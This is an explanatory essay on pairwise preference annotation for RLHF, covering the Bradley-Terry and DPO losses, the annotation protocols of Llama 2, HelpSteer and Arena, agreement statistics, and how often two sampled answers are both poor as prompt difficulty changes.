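# Pairwise preference annotation for RLHF, and prompts to which both sampled answers are poor

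## How comparisons of answers are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Usually, a person reads two of the model's answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these choices to train the model further. Researchers first used such comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and later to train models that summarized text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied the method to a wide range of requests, and their three-step procedure became the standard version. People preferred the answers of their trained model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and this result explains much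 of the interest that followed. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same year, and RLHF became standard practice.

### One prompt, two answers, one choice

A pretrained language model continues text, so it may respond to a question with stray text of the kind found on web pages. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, in this case written by people. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The resulting model is the first policy, the term for the language model in training when viewed as a source of answers. It chooses each next word at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can yield two quite different answers.

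The researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a 2026 course on RLHF. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes the color to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice form a preference pair, with A as "chosen" and B as "rejected".

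Developers collect these pairs in bulk. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from two variants of the model and had to choose one. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 pairs.

A policy produces too many answers during training for annotators to read them all, so developers train a reward model to take a prompt and one answer and return a single score. They usually start with a copy of the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a number, and train it on the preference pairs until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

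Then the policy itself changes. It answers a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 in OpenAI's case, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the sky example, the policy would drift towards answers that resemble A in whatever respects the reward model has picked up. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and sampled answers, is

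$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $r$ the reward model's score. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives this answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term penalizes the policy for differing from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the policy could produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where a high score is only weak evidence that an answer is good.

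### From choices to scores

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. RLHF borrows one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

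The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer a score of 1.2 and the vague one 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the Rayleigh answer is about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

Training then penalises the reward model for every choice that it predicted poorly. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

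$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the answer scored 1.2, and 1.31 if the annotator picked the other one. In the second case, the correction to the scores is almost three times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). Pairs that the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly change the model.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give the same 73% preference as scores of −8.8 and −9.8. Adding any amount to the scores of all answers to a given prompt, even a different amount for each prompt, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons therefore provide no information about whether an answer is good enough to use. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that answers written by people scored 0 on average, but that adds the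 same constant for every prompt and cannot determine where the answers to any one prompt belong on the scale. In practice, a reward model's scores are less arbitrary, because the same network scores every prompt and may apply what it has learned elsewhere. Even so, any standard of acceptability it applies must come from something other than the label on the pair being scored.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is less well justified than its wide use suggests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that the model came from matching players in games, and that it remains unclear why it should suit data in which annotators compare each answer with only a few others. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in his lecture. It is still used in recent work such as *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a project on judging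 AI-built websites by using them, where the reward model learns from human preferences through the same loss.

### Training without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model and train the policy on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the penalised objective above. The best possible policy for it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Turned around, this gives the score in terms of the policy:

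$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute in practice. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between scores, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

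The first fraction is the probability of the chosen answer under the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the frozen copy. Its logarithm is positive if the answer has become more likely, negative if it has become less likely, and zero if nothing has changed. The second fraction is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The difference between the two logarithms measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. As before, $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the frozen copy is penalised. The outer $-\log \sigma$ is the same as in the reward-model loss, with these log-ratios in place of scores.

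For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, both fractions equal 1, so the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.63. With such a small $\beta$, the policy can change a lot before the loss gets close to 0.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, with larger changes for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting, the model could degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older procedure at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues.

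For someone running annotation, the practical difference is which model trains on the compared answers. In the three-step recipe, they train only the reward model, and the policy then learns from new answers. DPO trains the policy directly on the answers the annotators read, so if the chosen answer contains a mistake, the loss pushes up the probability of text that includes it.

### Why people compare answers instead of writing them

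SFT already shows a model what a good answer looks like, so it is reasonable to ask why anyone would use comparisons instead. Every word of a written answer contains information, while a comparison records only a single choice. Touvron and colleagues recall that many on their team at first preferred written answers for this reason.

The usual reason for collecting comparisons is that judging answers is easier than writing them. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a web textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and calls this one of the core intuitions behind the data. Rafailov and colleagues claim only that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

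Meta's experience partly supports the idea. Touvron and colleagues found that even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, so a model that imitates them also learns from the bad examples, and its quality is limited by that of the best writers among them. People can recognise a better answer than they could have written. When the team compared 180 human-written answers with samples from its SFT model, the samples were often just as good. The team stopped collecting written examples at 27,540 and put more of its effort into comparisons.

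None of this measures how much easier judging is than writing, or on which tasks. The annotators at OpenAI agreed with one another only 73% of the time, though Ouyang and colleagues considered this high for such a complex task. The argument also assumes that one of the two answers is better than the other. Annotators who compare answers can only choose between the two the model produced, so they cannot supply what the model lacks, as they could by writing an answer themselves.

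### Why the comparisons have to be collected again

Practitioners prefer the two answers to be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model in training or from a recent version of it. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly refers to data from the policy as it stands at the current update. Lambert points out that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for answers from the current family of models.

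The reward model learns to tell apart the kinds of answers it has seen. As training changes the policy, old mistakes become rare and new ones appear. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on such unfamiliar answers, so Meta gathered new comparisons on its latest model before each cycle of tuning. One cycle of sampling answers, collecting comparisons and retraining is called a round. OpenAI's recipe can also be repeated, although most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues used came from their SFT models and only some from later policies. Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented", and argues for it partly on the grounds that several well-known models went through many rounds.

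If both answers must come from the current model, neither can be better than the best that model can produce, and on a hard enough prompt both may be unusable.

### Human comparisons in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method in which a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on code. Such checks require few resources and are harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly is not.

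AI judges have taken over much of the remainder. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that a preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI judge, and says AI feedback has become the default. But in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), AI judges' preferences on long answers with references differed substantially from people's and sometimes followed surface features such as length. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests where people will tolerate advertising in a chatbot's answer. A small model was the weakest judge on this test, but after DPO on human comparisons it did better than the leading models, which were given only instructions.

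The leading laboratories do not disclose how much human preference data they still use. Lambert reports that they guard it as a competitive advantage, and that on broader tests the best results have come from having people judge the hard cases and AI judge most of the rest. If that is common practice, human annotators probably see a disproportionate share of difficult prompts.

### Two programs that both fail

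Suppose a user asks for a program that lets two people edit the same document offline and then merges their changes so that both have identical text. The task is much too hard for the model being trained, and nobody has written tests for it, so an annotator receives the request and two sampled answers.

Program A runs and merges simple edits correctly, but when both people have changed the same sentence, it silently deletes one person's work. Program B has a sounder design but crashes immediately because it calls a library function that does not exist. The user could rely on neither program, so this is a both-poor pair. In a mixed pair, one answer is acceptable and the other is not.

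The annotator must still pick one. One careful annotator might pick A because it at least runs, and another might pick B because a crash is easier to notice and repair than lost text. If the annotator picks A, the pair enters the training data in the same form as the pair about the sky, with the program that deletes people's work marked "chosen" and the other marked "rejected".

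## How an annotator compares two answers

The rules of a project determine what an annotator can record about two failing programs. Meta's published rules for Llama 2, the family of chat models it released in 2023, required annotators to name a winner every time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer set of rules, which the chip maker Nvidia used to build a public dataset of just over 40,000 comparisons. Nvidia's annotators could also answer that neither response was valid.

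### Where the prompt and the two answers come from

Meta had its annotators write their own prompts and compare two answers, a format it kept to mainly because it allowed the widest range of prompts. The person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted, but may not be the best judge of the answers. Lambert mentions a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman, which is whether someone else should do the judging, since prompt writers might reward answers that flatter them or share their views. Splitting the two jobs makes long conversations hard to collect, because the writer must wait for the judge before sending the next message. Dialogues in Meta's data averaged 3.9 turns.

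Nvidia took its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots, so its annotators judged requests that other people had written. They first flagged unsuitable prompts, such as those with personal data or requests for medical advice, and nobody rated the flagged prompts. One flag, "beyond model capability", covers only tasks that a text model has no means of doing, such as opening a web page, reading a file on a computer or telling the date. The request for a program that merges two people's edits would therefore pass, even if all the model's attempts at it were poor.

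Two nearly identical answers give an annotator little to compare, so Meta used two variants of its model and also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words. Nvidia used two different models for each prompt, from a pool of 17 that included some with 2 billion parameters and one with 340 billion. This variety suits a public dataset for training reward models in general, but the data is not on-policy for a developer with its own model. It probably also produces more pairs with one good answer and one poor one, since a strong model may succeed where a weak one fails.

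The order of the answers should be random, because people may favor whichever they read first or last. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators on Nvidia's previous dataset preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second answers also received higher scores when annotators rated each answer individually, so answers from stronger models may have been shown second more often. If the order is random, any gap that remains in a large dataset must come from the annotators.

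### The choice, its strength and the reason for it

Meta's annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, each with its own guidelines. After choosing the better answer, they rated how much better it was: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". An annotator who was unsure could select the last rating, but still had to choose one of the two answers.

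Nvidia's annotators first rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and justified the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. They then compared the two answers by choosing from six options, which ran from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no midpoint. They were to prioritize overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. If the answers still seemed tied, they were to slightly prefer the shorter one. Finally, they explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could use a search engine but no AI tools.

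In these guidelines, the strength of a preference follows from the ratings. "Slightly better" means a gap of at most one point in helpfulness, "better" a gap of one or two, and "much better" a gap of at least two. If an annotator gives 2 to the program that silently deletes text and 1 to the program that crashes, the gap is one point, the same as between a perfect answer and a mostly helpful one. Both pairs can get the same label, so the label alone doesn't show how good either answer is.

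Developers can use this grade in training. Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference between the two scores in the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin is larger for stronger preferences, so the reward model has to score the two answers further apart when one is clearly better. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues instead tried multiplying the whole loss by the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3), which is similar to showing the model the clear-cut pairs more often. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, this version scored 92.7%, compared with 91.5% for both the ordinary loss and Meta's margin.

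Strong preferences are also easier to predict. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotator's choice on 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better" in its own test set, but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure", where guessing would give 50%. The grade is therefore a useful sign of how reliable a label is, provided annotators use it sensibly on poor answers. If an annotator considers a crash unacceptable and marks the text-deleting program "significantly better", either training method will give that pair extra weight.

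Annotators' habits affect the grades too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from the vendor Scale AI mostly chose the grade "better" for one answer or the other. Annotators from Translated, the vendor that handled the multilingual tasks, gave milder judgments. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the answers were closer in quality.

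Annotators' written reasons give some idea of what they were judging. A keyword search found that about half of the reasons mentioned correctness, about half mentioned coherence, and almost a third mentioned length. In the science and engineering tasks, 62% mentioned correctness. When both answers are poor, a reason such as "runs, but loses the user's text" is more useful to a reviewer than the choice itself, because it records that the preferred answer does not work.

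### When neither answer is valid

The seventh option in Nvidia's protocol, "Neither response is valid", is for answers "so bad that there is no point in identifying a winner". Both answers must have a helpfulness score of 1 or 2. Annotators should choose this option only for egregious failures, when neither answer follows the instructions or gives a correct result. If both answers do what the prompt asked without a critical error, the annotator has to state a preference.

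The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference, which had the same option, give the example of a prompt that asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer says 8 pm and the other says 10 pm. The correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving, so the annotator marks "neither". If the annotator had been forced to choose, one of the wrong times would have become the "chosen" answer.

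Longer answers are harder to classify. Nvidia defines an answer with a score of 2 as one that mostly misses what the user wanted but is still usable in a small way. Annotators are also supposed to mark an answer "better" if it follows some of the instructions while the other is completely wrong. The program that merges simple edits but deletes conflicting ones could fall under either rule, so one careful annotator might mark "neither" and another might choose it as the better answer. Two answers that each score 3, meaning they partly miss the user's goal, do not qualify for "neither", though the user might have no use for either. Annotators therefore use "neither" for the worst pairs and record many other pairs of poor answers as ordinary preferences.

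Three to five people judged each pair independently, and Nvidia removed the pair if even one of them marked "neither". A borderline pair was therefore more likely to be removed than any one annotator was to mark it. If each annotator has a 20% chance of marking the pair, and their decisions are statistically independent, the chance of removal is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, with three annotators and $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, with five. The released data therefore probably underrepresents the prompts that were hardest for the 17 models.

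### Forced choices, ties and "both bad" votes

Neither Meta nor Nvidia let annotators call two answers equally good. In the HelpSteer2 project, Wang and colleagues left that option out to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences. Their data offer some support for this. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison picked up differences that a five-point scale had missed.

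Some annotators wrote in their reasons that the two answers were equal, although they could not select a tie. In 22% of the samples, the annotators' preferences conflicted and averaged out to about zero, and Nvidia did not train on those samples. When several annotators judge each pair, forcing a choice between equal answers produces disagreement that the project can detect, but when only one does, it produces an arbitrary label that can't be distinguished from a real preference.

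As Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, survey researchers have known for decades that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. The distribution of answers changes sharply when a questionnaire offers "I don't know", an option that annotators lack when they must choose between two poor answers.

The best-known comparisons that allow draws come from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. Arena has collected more than 5.5 million votes on text answers, according to a talk by Gostev summarized by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026). Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of these votes, the largest containing 106,000, and found that 30–40% of the votes in each set were draws.

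Ranking systems like the one used in chess treat a draw as a sign that the two players are about equal. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption by leaving the ratings unchanged after every draw. This improved predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, whereas ignoring an equal number of randomly chosen votes made no difference. They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models in the rankings had little effect on how likely a draw was.

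Draws were neither clearly more nor clearly less common at the difficult end of the scale. This doesn't show that both-poor pairs are rare there, because a plain tie doesn't record whether the two answers were good or bad. As prompts get harder, draws between two good answers should become less frequent and draws between two bad ones more frequent, so the total could stay flat while its makeup changes. GPT-4.1 also rated the prompts' difficulty in general, without considering which two models had to answer them.

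Arena's visitors can record the difference by marking both answers as bad. Tang and colleagues give no separate figure for these votes, so their 30–40% is at best a rough upper limit on the share. LMArena (2025), the company behind the site, has since released another 140,000 conversations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of such data prepared for research, gives a win 1 point, a tie half a point, and both a loss and a "both bad" vote 0. These scores alone don't show whether a model lost to a good answer or both answers were bad.

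Scale AI's own comparison site offers a fuller set of options. The company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* lists them as "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad". The table compares the four designs.

| Options | Two equally good answers | Two failing programs | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only (Llama 2) | A winner, perhaps marked "unsure" | A winner | Whether either answer is acceptable |
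| Winner or "neither" (HelpSteer3-Preference) | A winner, usually the shorter answer | "Neither" or a winner | Which failure is less bad, if marked "neither" |
| Winner or tie (Tang and colleagues' data) | A tie | A tie or a winner | Whether tied answers are good or bad |
| Winner, "both good" or "both bad" (Scale AI) | "Both good" | "Both bad" or a winner | Which answer is better, if marked "both" |

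In all four designs, a vote for one answer doesn't record whether that answer was any good. An annotator who slightly prefers the text-deleting program can vote for it on Scale AI's site, and that vote will look the same as one for an excellent answer over a good one. A "both bad" button helps only if annotators press it even when they see a difference between the two bad answers.

A project can avoid this by asking annotators which answer is better and whether the better one is acceptable. When both answers are poor, the first question still records which is better, and the second records that neither is acceptable. Nvidia's annotators did something close to this, rating each answer before comparing the two.

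### Ratings against comparisons

Comparing two answers often gives a different result from rating each one and picking the higher score, so the comparison can be useful even when annotators also rate each answer.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. One group of crowd workers rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7, and another group compared the answers in each pair, with ties allowed. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, which disagreed with the direct comparisons in 59.4% of cases, according to the table of results. The text of the paper gives 58%, which the table lists as the figure for GPT-3.5.

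Most of the mismatches were cases in which one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The ratings favored one answer and the comparison the other in only 14.2% of all cases, though that is about a third of the cases in which both methods named a winner. Different people did the two tasks, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. Among those who compared pairs, agreement was only 62.7%, even with half credit when just one of the two said "equal".

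Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students both rate and directly compare the same answers, at different times and with the items reshuffled. The students' ratings implied the same preference as their own direct comparison in 60% of cases, and the opposite preference in 12%. So the choice of method changes the result even when the annotator is the same, though it seldom reverses the preference.

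Dsouza and Kovatchev found that annotators agreed with each other about as much under both methods, although developers often prefer comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable. A pair that caused strong disagreement in one task usually caused little in the other, which suggests that the difficulty came more from the question annotators were asked than from the answers.

In one example from Bansal and colleagues, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the answers separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. This may be because annotators who see two answers together notice how they differ, while those who see only one have to judge it against the request, which is the more relevant standard for deciding whether an answer is acceptable.

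The choice between comparisons and ratings also affected how good the trained model appeared to be. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its ratings, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a stronger model, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A team that uses comparisons for both training and evaluation may therefore overestimate its progress.

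When both answers are poor, it is best to keep both the comparison and the ratings. The comparison can show that one failing program is preferable, and the ratings can show that neither is good enough. If the project converts the ratings into a winner and a loser, it loses the information it collected them for, that neither program is good enough.

### What an agreement figure measures

Projects usually support the quality of their labels with a measure of agreement. Nvidia uses weighted kappa:

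$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Weighted kappa is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. In the version Nvidia uses, each disagreement is weighted by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so two annotators who call opposite answers "much better" lower the kappa far more than two who call opposite answers "slightly better". HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.890, which is very high for this kind of work.

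Nvidia calculated that figure after filtering. If a pair had more than three annotations, the team kept the three that agreed best. It then dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points on the scale from −3 to 3. Filtering raised agreement considerably in the previous dataset, for which Wang and colleagues report each stage. The raw kappa was 0.489. Keeping the three closest annotations and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

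Some of that rise would occur even if annotators ignored the answers. If three annotators each picked one of the six strengths at random, their picks would all fall within two points of one another in 60 of the 216 possible combinations, or 28%, and the filter would keep the pair. Among the pairs it kept, weighted kappa would be about 0.8. With five such annotators, the filter would remove nothing, because at least three of the five picks must be on the same side of the scale, and so within two points of one another.

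The raw kappa of 0.489 in Nvidia's earlier project shows that its annotators were not guessing. But the kappa of 0.890 was measured after filtering, so it is weak evidence of how often people agreed when they first read the answers. Wang and colleagues credit the figure to strict recruitment and quality control as well as to the filtering. Their project drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, and required relevant degrees for science tasks, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. A kappa measured after filtering cannot show how much these requirements contributed.

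Dsouza and Kovatchev saw a similar jump with ordinary students. Their weighted kappa for comparisons rose from 0.43 to 0.72 when they excluded the 13% of pairs with the strongest disagreement. Filtering can still be good practice, since a reward model gains little from labels that annotators can't agree on. Anyone judging a dataset needs the raw kappa and the share of pairs dropped at each step. They also need the "neither" votes, because HelpSteer3-Preference removed pairs with such a vote before measuring agreement.

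### Annotators who contradict themselves

Agreement between people does not show whether each of them would give the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had judged the same or nearly the same item twice. They used two datasets in which items are scored individually: PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the near-repeats. In PluriHarms, where the prompts were less alike, they differed by that much in 36%.

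In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. One person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as judgments with no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. For example, an evasive answer to a political question could seem balanced one day and unhelpful the next. In four cases the annotator had apparently misread the answer or the task. The researchers made these classifications themselves, based partly on the topic, so the proportions are rough.

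Such inconsistency can change the overall result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the errors did not cancel out. The scale may explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. As the researchers acknowledge, it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting annotators in this way improves a reward model.

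None of this is direct evidence about pairwise choices. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people's preferences to be fairly stable when one answer is clearly better, and see the main risk in questions of value and other ambiguous judgments. Choosing between the two failing programs is an ambiguous judgment, because whether an annotator thinks a crash is worse than lost text depends on what they have in mind at the time, and they might choose differently next week.

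Carelessness can produce the same pattern. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who treats a share $\eta$ of the pairs with care and flips a coin on the rest. If $p$ is the probability that a careful annotator prefers A, then

$$P(\text{label is A}) = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

If $p = 0.9$ and annotators take care on 80% of pairs, A wins 82% of the time. If $p = 0.5$, A wins half the time whatever the value of $\eta$, so one cannot tell from the labels alone whether annotators weighed the crash against the lost text or just clicked. Comparing their choices with an expert's doesn't resolve this, because the expert may legitimately prefer the other program. Liu and colleagues propose monitoring each annotator's self-consistency. If a project shows annotators the same pair again after they have had time to forget it, those with a firm view will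 usually pick the same program, while those who choose at random will do so only half the time.

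## Why prompts that are too hard or too easy yield little information

How often annotators face two failing programs depends mostly on how hard the prompt is for the model. The simplest measure of this difficulty is the success rate, $p$, the probability that a single sampled answer to the prompt is acceptable. If the model writes a working merge program once in ten attempts, $p$ is 0.1. A stronger model would have a higher $p$ on the same prompt.

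### The chance of a mixed pair

Suppose the model answers a prompt twice, and neither answer affects the other. Both are acceptable with probability $p \times p$, and both are poor with probability $(1-p) \times (1-p)$. A mixed pair can come about in two ways, because either answer can be the acceptable one:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 2p(1-p), \qquad P(\text{both poor}) = (1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{both acceptable}) = p^2$$

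| Success rate $p$ | Mixed | Both poor | Both acceptable | Pairs read per mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 81% | 1% | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 1% | 81% | 5.6 |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 10.5 |

The share of mixed pairs peaks at 50%, when the model's success rate $p$ is 0.5. It stays above 40% for any $p$ between about 0.28 and 0.72, so there is no need to aim for exactly half. When $p$ is near zero, the share is roughly $2p$, so halving $p$ nearly doubles the number of pairs annotators must read to find a mixed one. At $5 a label, which is within the range Lambert gives for human annotation, a mixed pair costs $10 at $p = 0.5$ and about $53 at $p = 0.05$.

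The table is symmetrical, but very easy and very hard prompts affect training differently. At $p = 0.95$, most pairs contain two acceptable answers, so the chosen answer is usually acceptable whichever one the annotator picks. At $p = 0.05$, the chosen answer is usually a failure, and DPO trains the policy to favor it over the rejected one.

If the model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 0.5, but no pair is mixed. For a set of prompts with average success rate $m$, the expected share of mixed pairs is $2m(1-m) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$, where $p$ is the success rate on a single prompt. For a given $m$, the more the prompts differ in difficulty, the fewer mixed pairs to expect. A project therefore needs an estimate of $p$ for each prompt, or at least for each kind of prompt.

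If the two answers come from different models with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance of a mixed pair is

$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$$

If a weaker model writes an acceptable answer 20% of the time and a stronger model, independently, 70% of the time, 62% of pairs with one answer from each will contain exactly one acceptable answer. The figure is 32% for two answers from the weaker model and 42% for two from the stronger one. This is one reason to draw answers from several models, as Nvidia did. But the stronger model wrote the acceptable answer in 56 of every 62 such mixed pairs, so a reward model could score well on them by learning to recognise the stronger model's style.

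Sampling more answers also helps. Among $k$ answers from one model, the chance of at least one acceptable and one poor answer is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

At $p = 0.1$, the chance of getting both a working and a failing program is 18% with two answers, 34% with four and 61% with nine, the most that OpenAI's annotators ranked at once. Nine answers make 36 pairs, of which six or seven on average contain one working and one failing program. But these pairs often share programs. If only one of the nine works, it appears in all eight such pairs, and the reward model gets only one example of a working program.

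### Poor answers can still differ in quality

These formulas treat an answer as either acceptable or not, which suits tasks with tests or a known solution, but most quality is a matter of degree. Of the two failing merge programs, the one that crashes has the sounder design. It might need only a correct library call, while the one that deletes text would need a new way of handling conflicts. An annotator who notices this and picks the crashing program has given a correct and useful label, even though both programs count as poor.

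A simple model shows how serious this objection is. Suppose each answer has a quality score, the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve, and an answer is acceptable if it scores above a fixed threshold. If a harder prompt shifts the whole curve down without changing its width, pairs with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer become rare. But the average gap between two answers is still about 1.13 standard deviations, so annotators have as much to compare as before.

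Labels can still be useful when few pairs contain both an acceptable answer and a poor one. A pair of poor answers gives the reward model no example of an acceptable answer, and how much that matters depends on how the two differ. If the better of two failed programs has a sounder design, the reward model can learn something that also applies to working programs. But if annotators prefer a program that deletes text because it at least runs, the reward model may learn to favor programs that avoid errors by ignoring the hard part of the task.

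Likewise, when an easy prompt yields two correct answers, the pair is nearly useless for learning about correctness. The answers can still differ in clarity or tone, and a developer who cares about those qualities can learn a lot from comparing them.

### What a constant added to every score leaves unchanged

Even when the annotator chooses correctly, the label doesn't indicate whether the chosen answer was good, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a prompt's scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

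Rafailov and colleagues prove that the missing constant makes no difference to the best policy, the one from which they derive DPO:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

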